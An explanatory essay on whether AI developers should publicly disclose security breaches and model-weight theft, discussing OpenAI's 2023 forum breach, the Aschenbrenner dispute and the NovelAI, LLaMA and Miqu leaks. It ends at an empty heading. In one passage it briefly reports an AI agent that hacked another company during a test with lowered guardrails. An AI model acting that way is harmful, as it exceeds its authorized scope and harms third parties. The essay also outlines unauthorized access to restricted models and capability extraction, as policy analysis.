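# Whether AI developers should publicly disclose security breaches and the theft of model weights

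## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and who can be told

A breach at an AI developer is unauthorized access to its systems, data or models, whether or not the intruder takes anything. Once the company discovers a breach, it has to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. OpenAI kept a 2023 breach from the public until the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024, and several of its competitors have since faced similar choices. The stakes are highest at frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, because a thief could steal a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make and that may be dangerous if misused.

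### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organization RAND (2024), explains why a thief would want a model's weights above everything else. The weights condense all the computing, data and research that went into the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wanted to produce such weights without stealing them would have to spend a similar amount and also find the data and methods. A thief would need only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half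 a cent for about 750 words of text. The architecture is the structure the model had before training, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

Someone who steals model weights makes a copy, so the developer's own file stays where it was and nothing appears to be missing. No one can recall the copy afterward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by many governments, makes this point about models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. Hosting sites can take such files down, which deters casual users, but people who have already stored or re-uploaded a copy keep it. After a theft, there may be no download page to take down. The developer also cannot repair the stolen copy, because a fix made on its own servers reaches only the people who use the model there.

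Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished knowledge of how a developer designs and trains its models. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others take a few sentences to explain. Weights run to terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers, but the secrets are scattered through code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the basis of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

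Stolen weights work immediately, while a stolen training method produces nothing until someone with chips, data and good engineers uses it. A thief without those resources could still sell the method, and it may improve every model its user builds from then on. The gains can be large. According to figures cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Because methods improve this quickly, many secrets lose their value over time. Competitors discover some of them independently within weeks, and a detail that would help a rival this month may be common knowledge in two years. This is one reason to think that a developer's case for keeping quiet about a breach can weaken with time.

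### How far the intruder got

The word "breach" covers events of very different weight, and it makes sense to order them by what the intruder reached.

The mildest breaches reach only ordinary business systems, such as email, customer records or software that the developer rents from a supplier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one such breach, an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. The attacker gains roughly what they would gain at a bank or a retailer, and the people at risk are mostly customers and employees. But business systems also hold passwords. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards institute's guidance on handling breaches, gives the example of an intruder who steals credentials from an office network and uses them to shut down industrial machinery. At an AI developer, an intruder could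 use the same route to get closer to the models.

Access to researchers' internal messages and documents about their work is more serious. The attacker gains algorithmic secrets and perhaps learns who in the company has access to what. OpenAI's 2023 breach belongs at this level. The damage is unusually hard to measure, because the intruder may only have had to read the material, and because the same notes can be worthless to one reader and very useful to another.

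An intruder may instead get to use a model that the developer has held back from general release. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. The intruder gains the model's abilities for as long as the access lasts. Because the model still runs on machines that the developer controls, the developer can in principle check what the intruder asked for and close the account. It cannot take back the answers, and an intruder with enough of them could train an imitation. The seriousness of the breach also depends on which model was involved. The same essay points out that developers keep internal versions without the usual safeguards, and others that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave so that they can study the result.

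Theft of the weights is the most serious kind. The thief can run the model indefinitely, unmonitored, and can retrain it to remove its refusals and other safeguards. They can also study it for weaknesses shared by similar models, including models the developer still sells, so the theft of one model may put the users of another at risk. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

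This order is based on immediate danger, and a different measure would change it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some algorithmic secrets are in certain respects more valuable than any single model, because they enable whoever has them to build frontier systems. A government that already has plenty of chips might gain more from stealing the researchers' messages than from stealing a model.

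The developer seldom knows at first which of these it is dealing with. NIST warns that estimating the size of an incident is often one of the hardest parts of the response, and a superficial search can leave an intruder active on systems nobody checked. An early finding that the intruder reached only a business system is therefore provisional, and a company that announces it may have to retract it weeks later.

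### Who can be told

NIST sorts communication about an incident into four kinds: coordination among those handling it, formal notification of affected parties and regulators, communication with the public, and usually voluntary sharing of threat information with other organizations. A developer can do any of these without the others, and the important difference between them is what each audience could do with the news.

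The board and senior executives can spend money, shut down important services and decide who else to tell. Staff can change their passwords and report odd messages they had ignored, and researchers are best placed to judge what a stolen conversation revealed. But a message to the whole company also reaches the culprit if they work there, and it is likely to leak before long.

Customers and business partners need to know about a breach so they can protect themselves by replacing credentials, watching for fraud or withholding sensitive data until the developer has fixed the vulnerability. They have the clearest claim of any audience to be told, though they often have the least interest in how the attack worked.

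Police can investigate and sometimes make arrests. Intelligence agencies can use classified information that private companies lack to compare the intrusion with others they have seen, and if a foreign state is behind the attack, they may be the only ones able to respond. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government's readiness for AI-related threats, includes a scenario in which a state steals the weights of a very powerful model from an American developer. A government can hardly respond to such a theft if the developer keeps it secret. Regulators can check whether the company kept its security promises, demand changes, and notice when several companies report the same kind of breach.

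Other developers can search their own systems for traces of the same attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with people from industry, government and civil society, found that when one organization discovers an attack, others often don't learn of it until it happens again. The experts consulted ranked better incident sharing as the field's second most important priority. Part of the reasoning is that attackers pay to develop or buy their methods, as NIST notes, and every defender who learns to spot a method reduces the return on it. However, fierce competition and lawyers' worries about antitrust rules and liability discourage developers from sharing.

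A developer can also tell the public about a breach. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that insofar as developers impose risks on the public, the public deserves to know what they are doing to reduce those risks. The argument is about safeguards and does not mention breaches, but it seems to extend to them fairly naturally, because a breach is evidence about whether the safeguards work. Most people can do nothing technical about a stolen model, but voters, legislators and investors can act on that evidence. However, a public statement also reaches the intruder, who learns that the developer has noticed, and anyone else considering a similar attack.

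### When, and in how much detail

A developer therefore has several options after a breach. It can tell no one outside a small group of executives, file a confidential report with a government agency, or send competitors a description of the attacker's methods that leaves out what the attacker took. It can publish a short notice at once and a longer one later, or wait until investigators have finished and then release a full account with a timeline and causes. It can also tell different audiences different facts, since competitors need to know how the intruder got in, perhaps within hours, and customers need to know whose data was exposed.

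Developers can have good reasons to delay disclosure. Early accounts are often wrong. Investigators sometimes want to gather evidence by watching an intruder before locking them out, although NIST warns that the intruder may use the time to get further in. If the breach involved an unreleased model, a full account would reveal that the model exists and perhaps what it can do. METR concedes that keeping a model secret gives it some protection, but observes that the risk of theft begins as soon as the weights exist, well before any release, so a model could be stolen before the public has heard of it.

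Delay also has drawbacks, though. Gekker and colleagues point out that a warning may be useless within months because AI systems change so fast. The developer also doesn't fully control the timing, since journalists may hear of the incident from someone else. Gekker and colleagues want companies to decide in advance which incidents they will handle internally and which call for coordinated disclosure. They add that existing response plans largely omit model theft, which suggests that a company discovering a theft would have to improvise much of its response.

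### Why the customs for software flaws do not settle the matter

Computer security has well-developed customs for disclosure, but they were designed for vulnerabilities rather than breaches or theft. A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. Typically an outside researcher finds it and tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and then one or both of them publish. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long mediated such cases, describes the process in its guide, *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

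A researcher who finds a flaw in a product can usually publish it if the maker delays, and the maker knows this. When a developer discovers a breach, the harm has already begun, and the only other party who knows may be the intruder. No outsider sets a deadline, and the company must decide whether to publish news that will embarrass it.

The usual reason to delay disclosure until a flaw is fixed is that telling the public earlier can give attackers the advantage, as CERT/CC warns. This reasoning applies reasonably well to a breach of a business system, where the developer can close the hole and then publish. It doesn't help a developer decide when to disclose the theft of weights, because no patch will ever reach the thief's copy.

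The two kinds of disclosure overlap in practice. An investigation into a breach may uncover a flaw in a supplier's software, in which case the developer becomes the finder and ought to tell the supplier. Some of CERT/CC's lessons also apply to both. Its guide describes disclosure as a series of steps rather than a single event, and traces most disagreements to questions of timing, how much detail to share, and whom to tell. It avoids the phrase "responsible disclosure" because each side defines "responsible" to suit its own values.

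### What weighs on the choice

A developer that admits a breach may lose some public trust, but one that conceals it may lose more if the breach becomes known. News of a theft also matters for proliferation, because third parties can learn from it how hard the model was to steal, what someone thought it was worth and who may now hold a copy. Markets react as well, and disclosure duties under US securities law depend on whether a breach is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A confidential report might bring government help without publicity, if the agency that receives it acts on it. A timely warning to other developers could stop the same attack from succeeding elsewhere. If a foreign state is the suspect, publicity may help or harm national security, depending on what intelligence agencies are doing about the intruders and how certain the attribution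 is.

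## OpenAI's 2023 breach and the decision not to announce it

On July 4, 2024, the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stolen details about the design of the company's technology. The public had not known about the breach until then. Two people familiar with the incident described it to the paper anonymously, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of the article, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

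The hacker took the details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest work, but did not get into the systems where the company houses and builds its models, so the theft was of algorithmic secrets rather than weights. The article does not describe the material further. It might have been anything from casual talk about a future model to a training method that could save a rival months of work.

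OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement body. According to the *Times*, they had two reasons. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not see a threat to national security.

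These reasons come from the two anonymous sources. An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, confirmed the incident and that the company had told its board about it, but her published statement doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't announce it publicly. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) presents the explanation as OpenAI's own claim, which goes a little further than the original report. The executives may have had other reasons that the sources did not know about.

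### No customer data

The first reason is the usual standard for personal data. If a company loses your card number, you can cancel the card, so the company owes you a prompt warning. OpenAI followed this standard in March 2023, when a bug in an open-source library exposed some ChatGPT users' payment information. It wrote to the affected users, apologized to all ChatGPT users and published a technical explanation. It did much the same after a breach at one of its suppliers in 2025. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) opens by saying that transparency is important to the company, and three weeks later OpenAI amended the notice to describe more exactly which users the breach had affected.

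In the spring of 2023, OpenAI published a full account of a software bug but said nothing publicly about a hacker who stole details of how it builds its models. These decisions are consistent if the purpose of disclosure is to warn people whose data is exposed. But that is an odd test for a company whose most valuable possessions are not customer data. OpenAI's first reason for not announcing the breach, that no customer or partner information was taken, would have applied equally if someone had copied all of GPT-4, and nothing else, instead of some forum posts.

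OpenAI's executives would presumably have treated the loss of GPT-4 differently. But then some other consideration would have decided the matter, and the reported reason gives no hint of what it was. (The company has since departed from this standard itself: OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) announced an intrusion in which it had found no sign of access to user data, though its Mac users did have to update their apps.)

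The first reason is more defensible if it means that the public could not have acted on the news. A customer can change a password, but an ordinary citizen can do nothing about a stolen training method. That is some reason not to issue a public notice, but it doesn't justify keeping the breach from the FBI, which could have investigated, or from other developers, who could have checked whether the same person had been reading their forums too. Only the second reason could justify not telling them.

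### A private individual

The second reason depends on a judgment about who carried out the intrusion. "No known ties to a foreign government" describes only what the company had found out. A hacker who works for a state has a strong incentive to appear independent, and an independent hacker can still find a foreign buyer afterward. Intelligence agencies are better placed than a private company to determine whether a hacker is acting alone. OpenAI's executives did not tell the FBI because they believed that no state was involved, but the FBI was one of the few bodies that could have tested that belief.

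OpenAI may well have been right about the hacker. No public evidence connects the hacker to a government, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for its view. It might even have known the person's name. But nobody outside the company could check. SecurityWeek takes a fairly relaxed view of the breach, but concedes that outsiders "must assume" it was no worse than OpenAI told its employees.

The executives seem to have thought they didn't need to report the breach because they believed the hacker was a private individual. That belief explains why they saw no national-security emergency, but even if it was correct, it doesn't explain why they didn't report a crime. Breaking into a company's computers is a federal crime whoever does it, and the FBI regularly investigates hackers who have no government behind them.

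The intruder's identity also tells us little about who else could have got in. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* reports that employees worried that if a private individual could breach the company's systems, China could too. The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* (2024), a statement by a group that campaigned for AI regulation, draws the same inference about North Korea and teams of criminals. The inference is sound for the forum, since a state can generally do what a lone hacker can. The statement also says it is "only a matter of time" before thieves take cutting-edge AI technology. That claim goes much further, because a chat forum is, or at least should be, easier to enter than a store of model weights.

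It is less clear how well OpenAI separated the forum from its models. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024), who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He was talking about insiders and gave no dates, so his testimony does not show that the 2023 hacker could have reached the weights. But an intruder who takes over an engineer's account gets that engineer's access. If Saunders is right, the models may at times have been less well separated from the forum than the phrase "did not get into the systems" suggests.

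The US government also had its own reason to want to know about the breach. GZERO Media points out that Washington restricts exports to China to limit its access to AI technology, and that this policy would need rethinking if Beijing could steal what it needs from poorly guarded companies. Officials can hardly judge whether that is happening if companies report only the intrusions they have already blamed on a foreign state.

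Together, the two reasons amount to a rule that a company should tell the public if customers' data is stolen, and treat the breach as a matter for the government if a foreign state is behind it. The rule would not cover the theft of a frontier model's weights by a criminal with no state ties.

### The Aschenbrenner memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on an OpenAI team looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than people, sent the board a memo at the time arguing that the company was not doing enough to keep the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. The memo's role in his firing and its connection to the breach are both disputed.

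In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against the theft of weights or key algorithmic secrets by foreign actors. He showed it to some colleagues and a few of the company's leaders, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he gave the memo to a couple of board members. Within days, he said, the leadership let him know that it was very unhappy. He gathered that the board had been hassling the leaders about security. He said the human resources department gave him an official warning, and someone there told him that it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

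OpenAI's stated reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. By his account, he had sent a brainstorming document on safety and security to three outside researchers for comment, after removing a sensitive reference. When he pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever a human mind can, by 2027 or 2028. He told Patel that the company had explicitly said it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because he had already been warned over the memo.

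OpenAI disputes Aschenbrenner's account. It did not respond to a request for comment on the interview, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, Bourgeois told the *Times* that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation." Accounts of the leak also differ. In Aschenbrenner's version, the recipients were outside researchers, but Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, repeats a report by *The Information* that the company fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists.

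Bourgeois added that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told its board about it before Aschenbrenner joined the company. This makes the order of events hard to reconstruct. The *Times* places the memo after the breach, which fits Bourgeois's account if Aschenbrenner heard about an old breach after joining and wrote to the board about it. But the article also identifies the breach as the incident he alluded to on the podcast, which cannot be the same one if Bourgeois is right, because it happened while Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI, a few weeks after he first wrote the memo.

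What is known about Aschenbrenner's start date favors OpenAI. He told Patel that he left just before his "cliff," when an employee's first shares vest, usually a year after joining. Fortune (2025) also reports that he spent about a year at the company. Counting back a year from the spring of 2024 puts his arrival around the time of the April 2023 all-hands meeting or later. Patel suggested to him that the team he joined had only just started, and OpenAI announced that team in July 2023. So there is a fair chance that Aschenbrenner and the *Times* were describing two different incidents. According to a note to the interview transcript, a link once attached to his words led to the wrong incident, but the note does not identify the right one.

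If there were two breaches, the public knows almost nothing about the second, unless OpenAI announced it at the time and nobody made the connection. OpenAI published no account of its own, so more than a year after the 2023 breach, people trying to work out how many there had been were comparing a podcast with a clause in a spokesperson's statement.

The dispute is more than an employment quarrel because OpenAI relied so heavily on its board in handling the breach. A board can substitute for outside scrutiny only if employees can bring it bad news, and Aschenbrenner says he received a formal warning for doing so. He is, however, describing his own firing, and he admits that he "ruffled some feathers" and was not always diplomatic about it.

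### What can be said for OpenAI

OpenAI's decision was more reasonable than the headlines of July 2024 made it sound. The hacker got forum posts but no models, and SecurityWeek called the breach "relatively insignificant." Executives also told the entire staff about it, which people trying to bury something do not usually do. In an open letter that Saunders attached to his testimony, current and former employees of AI companies complained that the companies had only weak obligations to share safety information with governments and none to share it with civil society, so the employees themselves did not think the law required much. A public statement in April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4, would also have tipped off the hacker and let others know that the company discussed its secrets on a forum that someone had already broken into.

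OpenAI's board also knew about the breach, but its oversight in April 2023 offers limited reassurance, because directors said seven months later that they could not rely on what management told them. In November, the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Board members complained of a history of withholding information, according to a letter to Altman from the Office of Senator Warren (2024). Altman later returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Nobody has connected these events with the breach.

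The strongest part of the defense is that the technology was not very dangerous. In June 2024 the *Times* asked Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, about the possible theft of her company's latest model. She said it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands. It might speed up a bad actor's work later, she added, but that was very speculative. The *Times* also reported that studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found AI not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. Meta was giving its designs away. If it could do that without any visible disaster, the argument goes, the theft of some notes about how to build such a system was hardly a public emergency.

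The argument is good but covers less than it seems to. Amodei was talking about a finished model, while the hacker took information about methods, which a thief could use in later, more dangerous models. Methods do become outdated, but that is a reason to delay publishing rather than never publish. By the spring of 2024, OpenAI could probably have released a short account at very little risk and explained its reasons in its own words.

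Amodei's answer was reasonable enough for the models of 2024, but it does not apply to the frontier models of 2026. In August 2026 the Office of Representative Casar wrote to OpenAI about an AI agent that had hacked another company during a test for which OpenAI had lowered the guardrails. Anyone who stole the weights could lower them too. The government's attitude has also changed. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) mentions that the US administration suspended two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 12. It is hard to imagine any administration suspending a chatbot of 2023. The letter was written to object to the opaque process behind such decisions, so it is better evidence of official alarm than of actual danger.

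The older judgment still applies to models that are no more capable than ones anybody can download, because a thief gains little by stealing them, but it doesn't apply to the models that developers now guard most closely. A forum breach like OpenAI's would be more serious at a frontier developer today, because the conversations would be about how to build systems with these abilities.

### What critics and Congress asked for

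Eight days after the *Times* story appeared, the Center for AI Policy called on Congress to pass mandatory breach notification laws, with penalties for negligent security and regular audits by independent third parties. It wanted companies to promptly disclose "any breaches or vulnerabilities" to the public. The Center argued that private businesses will put their own interests first, and that OpenAI's failure to inform the government showed that the company could not be trusted to admit its mistakes.

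Members of Congress asked for much less, at least about the breach. On July 22, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii sent Altman twelve questions (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). In one, they cited the *Times* story and asked what OpenAI was doing to stop foreign adversaries and other malicious actors from stealing a model, research or intellectual property. In another, they asked how employees could raise concerns about cybersecurity and whether any had done so. The remaining questions were about safety and employment more broadly, including whether OpenAI would keep its promise to spend 20 percent of its computing power on safety research, whether it would stop enforcing agreements that barred former employees from criticizing it, and whether the government could test its next model before release.

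None of the twelve questions was why OpenAI had kept the breach quiet. The senators did not ask whether there had been others, either.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on July 31. NDTV (2024) reported that he reaffirmed the 20 percent commitment, promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements except where they were mutual, and pointed to a new safety and security committee reviewing the company's processes. NDTV did not mention the breach in its report. Kwon also told the senators about an "Integrity Line," introduced in March 2024, on which staff could raise concerns anonymously. This at least partly answers the question about procedures, although the hotline did not exist at the time of the breach.

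Two more letters followed in August, and neither was about the breach. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, asked OpenAI for its revised non-disclosure agreements and for the number of employees who had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked about the hotline, the employee handbook, changes to safety reviews and Altman's outside investments. Orrick (2024), a law firm, lists five items in Warren and Trahan's request, and the closest to security is whether products had skipped safety checks.

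The letters about whistleblowers are still relevant, because the public learned of the breach from two people who were willing to discuss sensitive company information with a reporter. If the kind of agreements Grassley asked about had deterred them, the breach might still be secret. Protecting such people makes a concealed breach more likely to come out eventually. But it does not help anyone who needs to know within days, and which breaches come out still depends on who is upset enough to contact a journalist. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since enacted various reporting duties.

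### The argument from public trust

The complaints of 2024 rest on an argument that applies well beyond OpenAI. The employees' open letter provides some of its premises: AI companies have much non-public information about how adequate their protective measures are, they have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and not all of them can be relied on to share what they know. Applied to breaches, the argument is as follows.

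1. When someone breaches an AI developer, usually only the developer and the intruder know.
2. The developer alone decides whether the breach matters enough to announce, by a standard that outsiders can't see.
3. The developer has reasons to stay silent that have nothing to do with how serious the breach is, such as embarrassment or the worries of investors.
4. So the developer may be silent because nothing serious happened, or because something serious happened and it chose not to say so.
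5. Outsiders can't tell these two situations apart. The developer's silence therefore carries no information about whether its models and secrets are safe.

If the public also has a legitimate interest in knowing how well developers guard dangerous technology, developers should not be the only ones who judge their own breaches.

The fifth step is slightly too strong as it stands, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the chance that a developer suffers a serious breach in a given year, and *d* the chance that it would announce such a breach if it did. After a year of silence, the chance that there was a serious breach is

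*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 20 percent. If the developer announces nine out of ten serious breaches, a year without an announcement should lower our estimate to about 2 percent. If it announces half of them, the estimate falls to 11 percent. The estimate stays at 20 percent only if the developer never announces any.

The evidential value of OpenAI's silence depended on the kind of breach. The company did announce the exposure of customers' payment data, so its silence was some evidence that customers' data was safe. For thefts of technology that involved no customer data and no apparent foreign state, the reported standard put *d* at or near zero. Outsiders did not know this until July 2024. Before then, they could reasonably have assumed that OpenAI would announce the theft of design secrets, and been reassured that it never had. After the article,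 OpenAI's silence could no longer reassure them about the past or the future, and other developers' silence became somewhat less reassuring too.

The best reply is that announcing everything would be no better. A large company constantly deals with suspicious log-ins, infected laptops and stolen passwords. If it published every one, as the Center for AI Policy's phrase "any breaches or vulnerabilities" would literally require, few readers would find the one intrusion that mattered. Some trivial entries would become alarming headlines. The Center concluded from a single breached forum that OpenAI "is insecure," and a security team that expects this response to every notice has good reason to write vague ones. Somebody has to separate the serious breaches from the rest, and the developer knows its own systems best.

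This seems right about volume, and there does have to be a threshold. But it doesn't follow that the developer should choose the threshold privately, after a breach that would embarrass it. A developer could publish its threshold in advance and promise, for example, to announce any access to weights and any theft of unpublished research. If people believed the promise, they could infer from silence that the developer knew of no such incident.

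The 2023 breach was also not the kind of trivial incident the reply refers to. OpenAI's executives thought it important enough to tell the board and every employee. A rule requiring companies to disclose publicly whatever they tell their boards would lead them to tell their boards less. An auditor or regulator with access to a company's full record of incidents, including minor ones, would be harder to evade and could check that the company had announced the serious ones.

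## Model weights that leaked: NovelAI, Meta and Mistral

Model weights from NovelAI, Meta and Mistral leaked, and anyone could soon download them from public websites. The hacker who got into OpenAI's forum, by contrast, read about models but did not take one.

### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI is a paid service that generates stories and anime-style pictures. Its owner, the American company Anlatan, added the image generator on October 3, 2022. Three days later an intruder breached the company, and its software, including the image model's weights, began to circulate online.

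Anlatan's copyright complaints leave little doubt that model weights were stolen along with the source code, though descriptions of the breach often mention only the code. A post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces a complaint to Google about someone who was distributing "leaked checkpoint" files (saved copies of a model's weights) for NovelAI. The post also accuses the publisher of another image model, Anything V3.0, of infringing Anlatan's copyright. If the accusation is right, people were already building new models from the stolen one.

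Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* log lists a notice from NovelAI dated November 22. Eight days later, Anlatan (2022) complained to the code-sharing site GitHub that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. The user's page linked to downloads of the leaked software and included some of NovelAI's server code. Anlatan listed 23 copies of the page that other users had made.

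NovelAI eventually released the weights of its oldest anime model on a public Hugging Face page, *nai-anime-v1-full*. This is very probably the model that leaked, because the image service had been running for only three days when the intruder struck. NovelAI offered the weights for research and personal use and did not mention the breach in the description. It wrote that it had built the model on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was already free to download. The thief had therefore gained the results of Anlatan's additional training, which were valuable to a small business but far short of a frontier model.

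### Meta's LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023, and sent the weights to researchers whose applications it had approved. A week later, someone posted a torrent link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the files to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. That same day, somebody used Meta's GitHub page to propose adding the link to the official instructions. According to CyberScoop, several torrents were soon available.

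Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak. In a statement to Vice, quoted in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended how the company releases models. Meanwhile, Meta asked Hugging Face on March 6 and GitHub on March 20 to remove the copies, and both sites complied.

These requests mainly restrained people who were inclined to obey them, since a spammer who had the torrent could use the model without consulting Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a Stanford team that built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA and withheld its weights while discussing the matter with Meta.

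In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (U.S. Senate letter, 2023). They called LLaMA's appearance online regrettable but predictable, and seemed to doubt the word "leak," since Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, whether Meta was tracking what happened to them, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's computers instead. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science. On July 18, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, with weights that most businesses could use freely.

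### Mistral's "Miqu," January 2024

On or about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. It was an old model belonging to the French developer Mistral, and an employee of one of the company's customers had leaked it.

Nobody outside knew this at first. Some people guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized." (Quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it can run on smaller computers.) Others suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company liked to release models without explanation. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, early testers found that the model matched or beat Mistral's best public model in most tests, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher.

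About three days after the model appeared, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, ended the speculation. In a January 31 post on X, reproduced by TechBriefly (2024), he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers." He added that the copy had a watermark, which may be how Mistral knew where it came from.

Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to remove the model. VentureBeat reported that he left a comment under it suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution." He also told his followers that Mistral had made good progress since training the old model, which VentureBeat took as a hint that a rival to GPT-4 was coming. The admission therefore seems to have done Mistral very little harm, and it also served as advertising. Mensch had reason to be relaxed, since the model was out of date and Mistral had made it by retraining Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could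 download.

### Which of these were thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Taken literally, this is wrong, because an outsider broke into NovelAI and stole weights that the company had not shared with anyone. Anlatan confirmed under penalty of perjury that its model was in circulation.

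The statement is much easier to defend if it applies only to frontier developers. Bengio and colleagues make it in a passage about closed models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, a group that clearly excludes NovelAI's early image generator. No frontier developer is known to have confirmed that an intruder took its weights.

LLaMA and Miqu are better described as leaks by people with lawful access. Meta and Mistral had sent the weights to outsiders, and somebody then broke the terms by passing them on. The distinction between a leak and a theft is not perfectly sharp here. Meta's remark about the approval process leaves open the possibility that the person who posted LLaMA lied to get it, which would be closer to fraud, and the customer whose employee leaked Miqu might well say that the employee stole from it. But neither leak required anyone to defeat the developer's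 own defenses, so neither reveals much about how strong those defenses were.

Nothing that has become public in 2026 appears to change this, although the word "theft" now turns up more often. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organization's incident monitor, covers two events. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using networks of accounts to extract the capabilities of its model Claude, and it accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code from its programming tool, Claude Code. Neither event exposed Claude's weights, because an imitation trained on Claude's answers doesn't contain them and Claude Code is a separate program that uses the model.

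The lack of confirmed thefts at frontier developers is only weak evidence that none has happened. As with the breach of OpenAI's forum, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a developer would be to announce a theft.

### What the news tells other thieves

The main argument for keeping a theft secret, apart from avoiding embarrassment, is that news of it may help other people steal the model or get a copy from the thief.

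A confirmed theft shows other attackers that a developer's defenses can be beaten, which helps them decide whether to spend a year trying. How much they learn depends on who the thief was. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, so few professionals would be surprised to hear that a powerful state had succeeded. If two teenagers had done it, many more people would conclude that they could too. A leak like Miqu's shows instead that approaching a customer's employee may be easier than attacking the developer.

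The news also suggests that the model is worth stealing. This tells people little if the model is already on sale, since anyone can try it. It matters more for an unreleased model, which outsiders may not have known existed.

A stranger offering stolen weights, even those of a well-known model, might be selling a fake or a virus. The buyer can test a sample of the model's answers, as people did with Miqu, but the developer's confirmation that a theft took place makes the offer more credible. Takedown requests can have the same effect. Meta would not confirm the leak to Vice, but it effectively did so when it told GitHub that a user's copy was an unauthorized distribution of Meta's property.

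Finally, disclosing a theft may help buyers find the thief. A criminal who has stolen a model but has no customers would find it hard to advertise without attracting the police, and a developer that publicly names the suspect does some of that advertising for them. The developer can leave the name out, but the thief may then approach buyers privately, and those buyers will already know that a real copy exists.

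### What the news tells defenders

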